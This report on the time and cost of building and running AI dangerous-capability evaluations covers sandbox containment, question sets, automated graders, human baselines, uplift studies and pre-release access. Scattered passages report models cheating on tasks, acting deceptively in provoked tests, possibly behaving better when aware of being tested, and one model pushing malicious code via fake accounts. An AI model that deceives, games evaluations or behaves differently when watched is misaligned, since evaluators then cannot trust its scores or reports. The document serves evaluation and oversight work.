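AISI still allows some internet access, under tighter control, to keep its tests realistic. An attacker can look things up and download tools, so a model tested offline may seem less dangerous than it is. A team can reduce this problem by copying the necessary tools and websites into the sandbox, but each task then takes more preparation.

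Isolation may also change how a model behaves. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that AISI and Anthropic both found Mythos 5 to be the most aggressive model they had tested, but disagreed about why newer models behaved better. One explanation is better training. The other is that the newer models were more aware of being tested, in which case their good behaviour might not last outside the sandbox. Until someone settles the question, evaluators cannot safely relax containment just because a model behaved well in earlier tests.

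For most tests of hacking ability, AISI's approach looks better than a complete ban on internet access, provided that the evaluator monitors the tests live and blocks all access the task does not need. A newcomer without experienced security staff should start offline, although its low scores will be weaker evidence that a model lacks the ability. It may have no choice, because OpenAI said after the July incidents that it would review how outside organisations test its models, including their requests for internet access and the conditions for stopping a test. New evaluators will probably have to show that they can contain a model before a developer lets them test it.

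## How long does it take to build and validate the tests?

A set of written questions probably takes four to nine months to build and check, a suite of long agent tasks about a year, and a laboratory uplift study a year or more. These estimates are rough because evaluators often publish how many questions they wrote or how many experts took part, but rarely how long each step took. Besides writing the tests, a team has to find out how well people do on them and whether it can trust the scores.

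### Question sets take months of drafting and correction

Testers first have to decide what a correct answer would show. CSIS's *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners* recommends that the threat model include what an attacker can already do, which bottleneck the AI model removes, and how this changes the attack, for example its speed or scale. Even a very hard question can reveal little about danger if it tests a step that was never a bottleneck.

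AISI started writing questions before it had finished its threat models. In September 2024, after "several months" of this work, Grosse-Holz and Jorgensen explained in *Early Insights from Developing Question-Answer Evaluations for Frontier AI* that results from early question sets helped the institute work out its threat models in more detail, and that it then expanded and regrouped the questions. A newcomer can start on threat models and questions at the same time if it is prepared to discard some questions.

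AISI relies mainly on open-ended questions, with answers of 100 to 400 words, because models can sometimes get multiple-choice questions right by ruling out the wrong options. The writers try to ask what a real user would ask, but often write exam questions instead. They also write guidance on what counts as a correct, partly correct or wrong answer, and small mismatches between the question and the guidance can cause grading errors. For example, if a question asks only for the prime minister's name but the guidance also mentions the election date, an automatic grader may mark down a correct answer for leaving out the date.

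To find such problems, AISI usually puts each set through two or three rounds in which people or AI systems answer the questions and staff then revise them. If graders struggle to mark the answers, the guidance probably needs more work.

The next step is a human baseline. AISI discusses the choice of baseline in detail with the people who will use the results, so that they know in advance whether to worry if a model beats it. Experts with plenty of time and web access approximate the best that people can do, while novices with a time limit are closer to what an ordinary user could manage without AI.

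Collecting expert baseline answers can take hundreds of hours. According to Data Phoenix's *AISI finds leading LLMs are still vulnerable to jailbreaking*, the tests that AISI published in May 2024 included more than 600 expert-written questions on biology and chemistry. The baseline experts could search the web and had up to an hour. If that limit applied to each question, one expert answer to each of 600 questions would take up to 600 hours. Ten experts each working ten hours a week would need up to six weeks, or up to 18 weeks for three answers to each question.

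AISI ran these tests nine months after it began hiring researchers, so it took at most nine months to write the questions and collect the baseline, while also building tests in other fields. The estimate of four to nine months for a question set is based on this upper limit and on the "several months" that Grosse-Holz and Jorgensen mention.

A model that beats the expert baseline on such a test has not necessarily beaten laboratory specialists in their own subject. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* describes two private sets of more than 280 questions each, one in biology and one in chemistry. The human baselines were only 38% and 48%. AISI made the questions difficult on purpose, and its baseline group included professionals without a doctorate, such as people with at least four years in biosecurity policy.

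### Calibrating an automatic grader

Experts can't mark every answer. AISI typically collects five answers to each question, because a model's answers vary. For a set of 280 questions, that makes 1,400 answers per model. At ten minutes each, marking them would take one expert about 233 hours.

AISI therefore has another AI model grade the answers and uses experts to check it. The experts, who usually have doctorates in the subject, grade a sample themselves. Staff use part of the sample to improve the grader's instructions and the rest to test whether the improvement carries over to new answers. Grosse-Holz and Jorgensen found that better instructions helped most. Running the grader about five times and taking the most common grade also helped, but going beyond ten runs added little.

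They measure agreement with a statistic called Krippendorff's alpha:

alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement ÷ disagreement expected by chance)

An alpha of 1 means perfect agreement, and an alpha of about 0 means agreement no better than chance. The simple percentage of matching grades can be misleading. Suppose experts mark 90 of 100 answers wrong, and a broken grader marks all 100 wrong. The two agree 90% of the time, but alpha is slightly below 0. Alpha can also count confusing a correct answer with a wrong one as a larger disagreement than confusing it with a partly correct one. AISI's finished question sets typically have an alpha between 0.75 and 0.90.

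Staff also check the automatic grader for bias by comparing how often it and the experts mark answers from people and from different models as correct. A grader that is a little too strict is still useful for comparing models, as long as it is equally strict with all of them. By September 2024 AISI had found no sign that its graders favoured their own answers.

The team has to repeat some of this work as models change. When AISI tests a much more capable model, or one from an unfamiliar family, experts usually grade 50 of its answers for each question set. At ten minutes an answer, that takes one expert about eight hours. If a grader agrees with experts 80% of the time overall, its agreement on a sample of 50 could easily be anywhere from 69% to 91%. A sample that size is therefore large enough to catch a grader that has stopped working, but not one that has become slightly worse. It would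 probably have exposed the worse of the two AI judges in the 2025 joint exercise.

Checking automatic graders against experts matters most in specialist subjects. *SciHazard* (2026), which introduces a test of scientific misuse across 12 disciplines, argues that automatic judges without expert knowledge rely on superficial features of an answer. It proposes a grader that looks up relevant information first, and reports that this brings the scores closer to those of experts. Checking such a grader still requires expert scores for comparison.

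AISI used automatic graders to score laboratory protocols, which are step-by-step instructions for an experiment. Each protocol gets a score out of 10, and a score below 5 means it lacks something essential. AISI checked the scores by having selected protocols tried out in a real laboratory. This is much slower than asking an expert, but experts can be wrong about whether a protocol would work.

### What METR spent on human baselines

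Agent tasks take more work than questions, because each is a small computing project with its own files, tools and scoring program. METR has published the most detailed figures on the human effort involved. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, used 170 tasks from three suites:

- 97 from HCAST, which covers software, machine learning, hacking and general reasoning, and whose tasks take people from one minute to 30 hours
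- seven from RE-Bench, a set of machine-learning research problems designed to take an expert eight hours each
- 66 new ones that take a few seconds.

Before using a task, METR made sure that at least one person could complete it from the instructions. It then hired contractors with about five years' experience on average to attempt the HCAST and RE-Bench tasks in the same computing environment as the AI agents. METR recorded their screens and voices so that staff could check for cheating.

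The contractors made 558 attempts at these two suites, and 286 succeeded. Attempts at all three suites took 2,529 hours. Almost all of that time went on the 104 longer tasks, or about 24 hours of expert time per task. One person working full time would have needed about 15 months to do this work. Even so, 21 HCAST tasks had no usable human completion time, so researchers had to estimate how long they would take.

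METR and AISI both found that paying people for success can backfire. Some of AISI's participants typed a short wrong answer when a question looked too hard, so they could move on and earn a bonus on the next one. METR's contractors had a similar reason to guess quickly or give up. AISI now asks colleagues to look for ways to exploit a payment scheme before it runs a large experiment. It also prefers people it has worked with for a long time, but a new organisation has no such people to call on.

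METR decided to count only successful attempts, since a failure might show only that someone was bored or lacked the right expertise. Ignoring failures can make the hardest tasks look shorter than they are. But METR researcher David Rein explained in episode 47 of the podcast *AXRP* (2026) that using the failures well would require more people to attempt each task.

The choice of people matters even more, because the same task could count as very short or fairly long depending on whom METR timed. On five jobs in METR's own software, contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the staff who maintained it. Fixing one bug took a maintainer five minutes and a contractor 81.

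ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, recalculated METR's results to see how much such choices affect them. METR reports each model's time horizon, which is how long humans take to do tasks that the model completes about half the time. Taking failed human attempts into account raised the horizons by 28–47%. A systematic error as large as the usual difference between two people could shift them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. But the rate at which horizons double changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. ErnestScribbler could not test for the possible bias from stronger contractors attempting the harder tasks.

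A modest set of baselines may therefore be enough to show how fast models are improving, which is a Level 2 job. To rule out a danger at Level 3, a team has to know whether a model is above or below a fixed threshold. An error by a factor of 2.3 could easily change that answer, so the team needs more attempts per task and people who resemble those in the threat model.

### Turning tasks into hours and months

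A simple sum gives the cost of a baseline:

expert hours = number of tasks × attempts per task × hours per attempt

METR's 104 longer tasks had about 5.4 attempts each, and an average attempt took about 4.5 hours. Multiplying these gives roughly 2,530 hours.

Suppose a new team wants 60 tasks of three different lengths, with times from three successful human attempts at each task. Since about half of METR's attempts failed, the team should plan for six attempts per task. The table assumes that every attempt lasts as long as the task is supposed to take.

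| Task length | Tasks | Attempts per task | Expert hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 hours | 20 | 6 | 240 |
| 8 hours | 20 | 6 | 960 |
| 40 hours | 20 | 6 | 4,800 |
| **Total** | **60** | | **6,000** |

With 20 contractors each working 20 hours a week, the team would finish in 15 weeks, or about three and a half months. With ten, it would need seven months. Recruiting the contractors and fixing the tasks they find broken could add another month or two.

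Writing all 60 tasks would also take the three designers in a minimal one-area team about nine months, if each task takes one designer two weeks (an assumption, not a published figure). Contractors can start on the first tasks while the designers write the rest, so the whole suite would take about a year.

At an assumed $100 an hour, the baselines alone would cost $600,000, slightly more than a 15-person team's entire annual contractor budget in IFP's cost model.

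The 40-hour tasks account for 80% of the hours. If each of those 20 tasks instead took a month of full-time work, about 160 hours, they alone would need 19,200 hours and keep the same 20 contractors busy for 48 weeks. Hiring more people would shorten this, but they would have to be experts willing to spend a month on a problem they have roughly an even chance of failing to solve.

### Longer tasks and simulated networks

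Evaluators already avoid some of this work by estimating how long their hardest tasks would take a person instead of timing someone. Rein gave the example of a task to break a modified version of an old security algorithm, which he thought METR had never timed anyone doing. AISI relies on experts to estimate how long the tasks in its cyber suite take.

Estimating how long tasks take humans saves months but makes the results less certain. Cotra, who works at METR, notes in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) that METR has few very long tasks and has often guessed how long they take humans. METR put the time horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The interval was so wide partly because METR had too few tasks that were hard enough for the model. Since May 2026, METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*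 has warned that any measurement above 16 hours is unreliable with that task suite.

A team can also waste effort by measuring too carefully how long people take on tasks where this matters little. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, analysed 228 of METR's tasks and found that, for tasks that take people between about two and 30 minutes, the time taken is almost unrelated to how hard the task is for AI. Above 30 minutes, longer tasks are harder for models. A new team should probably spend its expert hours on tasks that take more than half an hour.

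METR's recent work suggests that building harder tasks can take about a year, even for one of the most experienced teams in the field, although METR was doing other research at the same time. In autumn 2025, when most of its original tasks took contractors eight hours or less, METR was already building longer tasks and repairing older ones. It enlarged the suite in January 2026, but METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) says it soon needed even longer tasks. METR published its next update on 20 November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the update added more open-ended work and tasks that would take people far longer than the original ones.

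Open-ended tasks also take staff time to score. A program can check whether code runs, but METR's own staff had to score some of the new work, and they have to do this again for every model the team tests.

Cyber ranges are probably among the slowest agent tests to build, since designers have to set up a whole network with a working route through it. In early 2026 the AI Security Institute published results for seven models on two ranges it had built itself, but evaluators rarely disclose how long a range took to build. If an expert needs 40 hours to get through one, six timed attempts would take 240 hours of expert time.

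A range also needs a trial run before any model uses it. One person following the written instructions from start to finish might have caught the mistake that contributed to AISI's July 2026 incident.

### Uplift studies take longest

Uplift studies usually match the threat model more closely than question sets or agent tasks, but they take more organising. The team has to recruit volunteers, assign them at random to work with or without AI, wait for them to finish and then grade their work. Ilott and Leung describe choosing "representative users", such as novices or computer science undergraduates, who stand in for the people in the threat model.

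Written exercises are the quickest kind of test. In one AISI study, people without a scientific background who used AI had 4.7 times the odds (confidence interval 2.8 to 7.9) of writing a feasible laboratory protocol compared with people who had only the internet. If 20% of the internet group had succeeded, for example, that odds ratio would mean a success rate of about 54% in the AI group.

Two other biology studies show how much longer it takes to measure practical work than written plans. OpenAI asked people to write plans in a January 2024 study. The laboratory group Active Site published a trial in February 2026 in which novices carried out practical tasks.

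| | OpenAI | Active Site |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 50 biology experts and 50 students | 153 novices |
| Work | Written answers | Practical laboratory tasks |
| Time needed from each person | Hours | Weeks |
| Result | At most a mild benefit | No significant difference in completing all the main steps |
| Age of the test results or model at publication | GPT-4 had been on sale for 10 months | 6–8 months since the trial |

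Active Site ran its trial between June and August 2025. Four people with AI (about 5%) completed all the main steps, compared with five people with only the internet (about 7%). These are too few to say much about a difference in either direction. When the researchers combined the individual tasks, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74, meaning AI made success less likely, to 2.6.

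The trial is good evidence that the AI models of mid-2025 did not turn most novices into competent laboratory workers within weeks. It is weaker evidence that they gave no dangerous help, because it might have missed even a doubling of the success rate. A trial would need about 320 people in each group, roughly four times as many as Active Site had, to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 6.6% to 13.2%.

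Few evaluators have recruited on that scale. METR's first study of whether AI speeds up software developers had 16 participants, and METR says a longer follow-up had about 40 by late 2025. Those participants could work from a computer.

The delay before publication weakens the evidence further. By the time Active Site's results came out, METR was already measuring newer models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex. About eight months passed between the start of the trial and publication, and the team must have spent time before that designing tasks, getting approval and recruiting. A newcomer should therefore allow at least a year. By then, a finding of no benefit will apply to models that many users have already replaced.

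The gap between AISI's protocol study and Active Site's trial also shows why one kind of study can't replace the other. Writing a good protocol requires knowledge that a model can supply, but carrying it out also takes manual skill and the ability to notice when something has gone wrong. The studies may have differed in other ways, including the models they used, so they don't show how much each factor matters.

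METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a faster design. METR gave every participant the same programming task, making a training script run faster, and randomly assigned them to one of two models, so nobody had to work without AI. People using the newer model, Fable 5, needed about 4.4 hours to match what people using Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a speed-up of about 1.8 times. METR describes this pilot as unpolished, but a team could repeat it with each important new model, using days of volunteers' time instead of weeks.

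The design shows how much more useful the new model is than the old one, but not how much either adds to what people could do alone. A safety decision may depend on the latter, so a team would still need an occasional study with a group that has no AI.

### Building a test by contract

A government that lacks the staff to build a test can ask a company to do it. CAISSI signed a research agreement with Scale in February 2025. The first result, the DualChem chemistry test, came out 20 months later, on 28 October 2026.

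*Introducing DualChem* (Sehwag, 2026) describes a test of 600 questions that either an honest researcher or someone planning harm could ask. Chemistry experts wrote the questions, and doctoral-level reviewers checked each one before it went into the set. Government experts helped choose the topics. Scale then ran the test on more than 30 models, which answered about half the questions correctly on average. The best model answered about 67% correctly.

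The project also included a small uplift measurement, in which people with a bachelor's degree in chemistry scored about 32% on written questions without AI and about 48% with it. Like AISI's protocol study, this does not show what the same people could do in a laboratory.

The 20 months are an upper limit on how long the test took to build. The parties first had to choose a subject, and Scale's head of policy told FedScoop that the government picked chemistry. The centre's changes of name and leadership may also have caused delays, and Scale may have finished the questions well before it published the results. The company says it could repeat the process in any field the government cares about, and a second test would probably go faster now that the agreement and working methods are in place.

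Still, the contract does not seem to have saved time compared with AISI, which had more than 600 questions of its own within nine months of hiring its first researchers. But it did give CAISSI a large test in a specialist field without employing a team of chemists to write it.

Contracting out can make a test harder to keep secret, because more people see the questions. Scale kept the data private so that models could not learn the answers in training. A government that buys a test this way should also find out whether the contractor sells data or services to the companies whose models it will test. Scale's business is building tests and evaluation systems for the public and private sectors.

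Small contracts are another option. In November 2024 the AI Security Institute launched a bounty for outsiders to design new tests or scaffolds. This can bring in ideas a team would not have had itself.

### What AI can speed up

AI now does some of this work. AISI was already using AI systems in 2024 to try out draft questions and mark answers. ErnestScribbler used AI to write nearly all the code for the reanalysis of METR's data. Programming takes much of the time needed to build agent tasks, and a program can often check whether the code works, so AI probably shortens that step considerably, though nobody seems to have measured by how much.

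Design is harder to hand over to models. For its November 2026 update, METR asked models to come up with new evaluations and had its own researchers score them. According to Newsroom America, the staff considered none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. A model may still help produce variations on a task a person has designed, but a team that relied on it to decide what to test would probably end up with a large suite that measures the wrong things.

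The DualChem results point to a similar weakness. Sehwag reports that models could often tell that a question might have a harmful use, but their ratings of the danger's severity matched experts' ratings only weakly. For now, specialists have to decide which questions matter and supply the grades that a team uses to check its automatic grader.

AI can't replace the participants in a human baseline or an uplift study, because both measure people. In the example with 60 tasks, AI might cut the nine months of writing to a few weeks. Twenty contractors would still need three and a half months to attempt the tasks, so the suite would take about four or five months instead of a year. AI would save less time on a laboratory trial, since most of the trial is spent recruiting volunteers and waiting for them to do the work.

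AI may make baselines harder to collect. Kwa and colleagues had to discard some HCAST attempts for reasons such as contractors using prohibited AI tools. In RE-Bench, METR let people use AI, which may have raised their scores. As more professionals rely on AI at work, evaluators will find fewer who are used to working without it, and those people may no longer be typical of the attackers in a threat model.

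## How long does it take to test one model, and how much time do evaluators get?

METR needs at least one to two weeks to test a new model, even when its test suite is already built. A deep assessment takes several weeks. Where dates are public, outside evaluators had between a few days and three weeks with a model before its release. That is enough time to run existing tests, but often not enough to follow up a surprising result.

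### The steps in one round of testing

METR starts by connecting the new model to its scaffold and watching how it behaves. If the model is unreleased, staff also have to control who can use it and deal with quirks in the developer's interface. For example, OpenAI's interface for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max lacked a setting for generating several answers at once. METR's scaffold therefore used more tokens at each step, and METR raised the token limit to 32 million per attempt, the most it had ever allowed. With an open-weight model, METR has to find a company that runs it correctly and keeps no copy of METR's private tasks.

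The next step is elicitation, in which staff use a small development set of tasks to choose a scaffold and fix failures unrelated to the model's ability. They keep these tasks out of the main test because, as the AI Security Institute warns, using the same tasks for elicitation and scoring can make a model look more capable than it is.

In the main test, the model attempts each task six times, for about 1,000 runs in total. Single attempts would be less reliable because results can vary between runs. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

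The runs should take about a day, but the infrastructure breaks or a task turns out to be faulty, and staff have to restart some runs. They then check whether the model had enough tokens and whether it cheated. Software flags suspicious runs, and several people review them before METR settles the scores. For GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, an automated monitor flagged 27 of 385 runs, and reviewers decided that 14 of those involved real cheating.

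Since the runs take only about a day of the one to two weeks, faster computers would save little time. More reliable tasks and more reviewers would probably help more. METR's figure describes experienced staff using tasks they know well, so a new team should perhaps allow a month for its first round, although this is a guess.

The length of a round also limits how many models a team can cover. A team that tests one model at a time and spends two weeks on each could cover 26 a year, with no time left to build new tests. In May 2026 METR had no time horizon for Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 or GPT-5.5, and it warned that it could not promise to cover every important release.

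### AISI's three tiers

In 2024, AISI was piloting a system in which quick tests decide whether a model needs slower ones.

| Tier | Work | When AISI would use it | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Light | Automated tests | To spot possible concerns quickly | A few days, or 1–2 weeks with quality checks and a report |
| Standard | Elicitation tailored to the model, new attack strategies, some expert red-teaming | Light tests suggest a relevant rise in ability | 1–2 weeks |
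| Elevated | Full expert red-teaming, sometimes an uplift study | A large jump in ability, or worrying results from standard tests | Several weeks |

In red-teaming, AISI's experts either work through the steps of a fixed scenario, such as a particular crime, or give the model a broad goal, such as making a lot of money, and see how far it gets. Red-teaming can reveal things an automated test would miss. But experts usually try each scenario only once, so the results are weak evidence of how often a model would succeed.

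The system saves time only if the light tests reliably detect signs of dangerous abilities. AISI says these tests have low accuracy and give little confidence that they show the best a model can do. If a light test misses a dangerous ability, nobody starts the slower tests that might have found it. AISI said it did not yet know how well results from one tier predict results from the next.

AISI described the tiers as an ideal it was working towards, and it does not appear to have published revised durations. The 2024 figures may now be too short for tests of agents, although better automation may have offset some of the extra work.

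### What access did evaluators get?

Developers often give evaluators a checkpoint, a version of the model saved during training, instead of the final model. In the table, a dash means the length of access is unclear.

| Model | Release | Evaluator | Days | Kind of access |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | December 2024 | METR | – | Earlier checkpoint |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | METR | 7 | Earlier checkpoint |
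| Claude Sonnet 4 | May 2025 | Outside evaluators | 7 | Pre-release access |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | METR | About 21 | Visible reasoning in some tests, background information |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | Apollo | – | Limited view of reasoning, version without safety training |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September 2025 | Apollo and AISI | Under 7 | Pre-release access |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | November 2025 | METR | About 14 | Two checkpoints, visible reasoning in some tests, answers to questions |
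| GPT-5.6 Sol | June 2026 | METR | – | Final model, version without safeguards, visible reasoning, answers to questions |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | September 2026 | AISI | – | Reportedly none until US officials had tested it |

The figures for GPT-4.5 and GPT-5 come from METR and OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025). Those for the two Claude Sonnet models come from *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026).

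The number of days can overstate how much time an evaluator had with a usable model. METR's log for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max shows how the two weeks went:

- On 4 November, METR received an early checkpoint.
- On 7 November, it received a second checkpoint.
- On 11 November, it learned that the second checkpoint was the final one.
- On 12 November, it learned that a bug might have affected that checkpoint, and that it should ideally run its tests again.
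- On 14 November, it sent OpenAI a preliminary report to review.

METR collected almost all the results in the published report in the few days it had after the bug notice. Infrastructure problems also prevented a fully fair comparison between METR's scaffold and OpenAI's.

The kind of access evaluators have affects what they can find. In tests designed to provoke deception, Apollo found that GPT-5 took deceptive actions in about 4% of runs, while a version without safety training did so in 28%. Evaluators who tested only the ordinary version would not have learned how the model might behave if someone removed its safety training.

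Seeing a model's reasoning helps evaluators tell whether it is failing on purpose. According to METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025), an automated review of GPT-5's reasoning helped show that the model was unlikely to be underperforming on purpose. With GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR studied the reasoning in only 81 runs. OpenAI did not guarantee that it would retain no data from the version with visible reasoning. METR normally requires that guarantee for its private tasks, so it probably could not use this version for most of its suite.

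Developers can also save evaluators time by answering questions. For example, METR asked OpenAI whether it had trained the model to hide its reasoning and whether it knew of techniques that would greatly improve the model's scores. Testing for these things could take weeks. But METR did not verify the answers, so its conclusions depended partly on trusting OpenAI.

By June 2026, evaluators were getting better kinds of access. For GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) had the final model, a "railfree" version, the model's raw reasoning and a guide to setting up OpenAI's own scaffold. METR still did not get a measurement it considered robust, because the model cheated so often.

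Governments can restrict access too. Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, relayed a Politico report that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep their latest models, Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, from AISI until American authorities had tested them. Neither company confirmed the report to Kelly. METR's *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control* lists an evaluation of Claude Opus 5.5, done in partnership with a developer, on the day the model came out, so METR seems to have had early access that AISI reportedly did not.

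Stanciuc (2026), in *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers*, reported in August that the White House had completed a framework for testing models before release. If American officials test first and the release date stays the same, foreign evaluators have fewer days to test.

A staged release could give evaluators some of that time back. OpenAI first released GPT-5.6 to a small group of trusted partners, at the US government's request, and planned a general release within weeks, according to its *GPT-5.6 Preview System Card* (2026). Evaluators could keep testing during such a preview, and the developer could delay the wider release if the tests revealed something serious.

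### Did OpenAI cut its testing time?

In April 2025, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had recently given its staff and outside groups just days to evaluate new models. The newspaper cited eight people familiar with the matter, according to *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025). City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push* reports that GPT-4, by contrast, had six months of testing. One tester called the new pace "reckless".

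The complaints were also about which models OpenAI tested. The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development* reports that OpenAI had promised to train models further on specialised data to see whether they could help with biological weapons, but had done this only with older, less capable models. A former employee also criticised the company for testing checkpoints instead of the models it released.

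OpenAI replied that automation had made its testing more efficient and that the checkpoints were nearly identical to the final models. Its head of safety systems, Johannes Heidecke, said the company had a good balance between speed and thoroughness.

The argument about automation is reasonable for light tests, since METR can in theory finish 1,000 runs in a day. It is weaker for elicitation and checking results, which still take people's time. The reply about checkpoints would be more convincing if evaluators could repeat a few tests on the final model. The bug in GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, seven months later, showed that even a checkpoint a developer considers final can have problems that affect results.

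The comparison with GPT-4 probably exaggerates the cut, because the six months included work to make that model safer as well as testing its capabilities. OpenAI still spends longer than a few days on some safety work. It reports in *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) that it spent "multiple weeks" looking for and fixing weaknesses in the model's safeguards.

After the complaints, outside evaluators' time with each model varied from less than a week to three weeks. METR had one week with GPT-4.5 before the Financial Times report, three weeks with GPT-5 after it, and two weeks with GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, a smaller update. Anthropic gave Apollo and AISI less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5. Developers seem to decide case by case, so an evaluator cannot count on getting as much time as it did before.

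### What the European code requires

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which applies to developers that sign it, treats at least 20 business days (four weeks) as appropriate for most evaluations of severe risks. Every period of known length in the table is shorter, although GPT-4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4 came out before the code did.

The code also requires "appropriate" access without defining it precisely. Charnock and colleagues think outside evaluators should at least be able to question the model before release, see its reasoning and use versions with fewer safeguards. They base part of this on a rule about monitoring models after release, which they argue should also apply before release because the costs and security risks are similar. They accept that other readings are possible. Where relevant, developers should also share the instructions the model runs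 with, past test results and information about its training data.

Charnock and colleagues argue that limited access leads evaluators to miss some dangers and overstate others. Evaluators are more likely to miss a danger if they cannot switch off safeguards or have no time to build a better scaffold. They can overstate one when they cannot repeat a test or learn enough about the model to interpret a surprising score. More time can help a team find and correct mistakes like the setup error that gave GPT-6.2 Astra a head start in AISI's simulated network.

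There is more evidence that evaluators miss dangers. Researchers have used access to the internal workings of open-weight models to find harmful behaviour that ordinary prompts did not reveal. As of January 2026, no outside evaluator had tried this on a closed model, so it is unclear how much more they would find.

Better access can partly make up for a short test. Suppose a model gives a particular dangerous answer once in 1,000 attempts. An evaluator that sees only the answers may need thousands of attempts to measure that rate. If the developer also shares the probability the model assigns to each next word, the evaluator can calculate the chance of that exact answer directly. But Charnock and colleagues do not think one kind of access can fully replace another, and evaluators usually need more time to use deeper access well.

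Developers have reasons to resist deeper access and longer evaluations. Deeper access could leak trade secrets or help someone misuse the model, and supervising a longer evaluation takes up staff time. A longer evaluation must also either delay the release or start on an earlier checkpoint, which may differ too much from the model customers get. As a compromise, evaluators could do the slow work on an early checkpoint and repeat the light tests on the final model, which should add only a few days.

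Charnock and colleagues think developers could already let evaluators train a model further on their own data and see the probabilities it assigns to words, without much security risk. This access would help most with ruling out a danger, since a determined attacker might retrain a stolen model.

### What fits into one, three or six weeks?

AISI's durations allow a rough calculation. Suppose that light tests take three business days, standard tests take five to ten, and quality checks and a report take five:

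3 + (5 to 10) + 5 = 13 to 18 business days

Elevated testing has to fit into whatever time remains. The table assumes the suite is ready, access works on the first day, and each tier starts only after the previous one finishes.

| Access | Business days | What fits | What does not fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 week | 5 | Light tests and a brief summary | Standard tests, a full report |
| 3 weeks | 15 | Light tests, plus standard tests if they take no more than 7 days | Elevated tests |
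| 4 weeks (EU code) | 20 | Light and standard tests, with 2–7 days to spare | Most elevated tests |
| 6 weeks | 30 | Light and standard tests, plus 12–17 days of elevated tests | A new suite, a laboratory uplift study |

One week is enough for Level 2 work, such as comparing a new model with its predecessor on the same automated tasks. It is a poor basis for a Level 3 conclusion unless the model falls far below the threshold. For example, when METR tested o1-preview in September 2024, it found that the model did no better than the best public model it had tested, but could not confidently put an upper limit on what o1-preview could do.

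An evaluator with three weeks has almost no time to recover from mistakes. If a developer reports a bug after eight days, as OpenAI did with GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, the evaluator may have to drop its standard tests to repeat the light ones. Charnock and colleagues also find that evaluators with three weeks or less usually cannot design new methods, adapt old ones or build a scaffold for the model.

Six weeks gives experts two and a half to three and a half weeks for red-teaming or a small uplift study with written tasks. That would make a negative result much more convincing, but an evaluator would still need its volunteers, questions and graders ready in advance.

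A larger team can test several areas of risk at once, but it cannot easily shorten the sequence of tests, because the light tests must come first to determine what the experts look at. An evaluator can save more time by agreeing on the legal terms, sending its questions and testing the connection before the model arrives.

### Starting before release

Even access six weeks before release may come too late for some risks. A developer may use a model for its own research long before selling it, and a thief could steal the model during that time. METR noted that if it had found serious risks of this kind in GPT-5, the best time to act would have passed before it got access. AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (October 2026) also warned that risks were emerging earlier, during development.

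Placing an evaluator's staff inside the company is one way to start testing sooner, and a compulsory wait before internal use is another. In *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing*, annawang (2026) proposes that developers test each new checkpoint for a fixed period before using it internally for anything else. The period would start at 10 days and might later rise to 90. The developer would first give an auditor a hash, a short code that identifies the exact version of the model, so that the developer could not secretly swap in a different one.

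Ten calendar days include only six to eight business days, which is enough for light tests and, at best, a quick report. Ninety days would be enough for all three of AISI's tiers and several repeats. But that wait would slow a company's research considerably, and developers would probably resist it unless their competitors had to wait too.

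## How soon do the tests stop working?

Even a long testing period achieves little if the test suite can no longer measure the model. Suites of software tasks can reach this point within months. METR enlarged its main suite in January 2026, and on 8 May it warned that the suite could not give reliable results for the most capable models.

A test suite that is sound when finished can lose value in four ways. Models may come to pass nearly every task, cheat to raise their scores, or behave differently because they recognise a test. A compute limit that was generous for older models may also stop newer ones before they have shown what they can do.

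### Saturation and the time horizon

METR's time-horizon results show how quickly a suite can saturate. METR first estimates how long each task takes a human expert. For each model, it then fits a curve that predicts the chance of success from the human time:

chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + (t ÷ h)^b)

Here t is how long a task takes a human, and b sets how steeply the model's success rate falls as tasks get longer. The model's time horizon, h, is the task length at which METR expects it to succeed half the time. If h is two hours and b is 1, the curve predicts success on 80% of half-hour tasks, 50% of two-hour tasks and 20% of eight-hour tasks. Evaluators sometimes report the 80% time horizon instead, which in this example would be half an hour.

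The time horizon measures how hard the tasks are, not how long a model can work unattended. When agents can do a task, they typically finish it several times faster than people do. METR's tasks have clear instructions and answers that a program can score, and METR found that agents do substantially worse when people judge the work as a whole.

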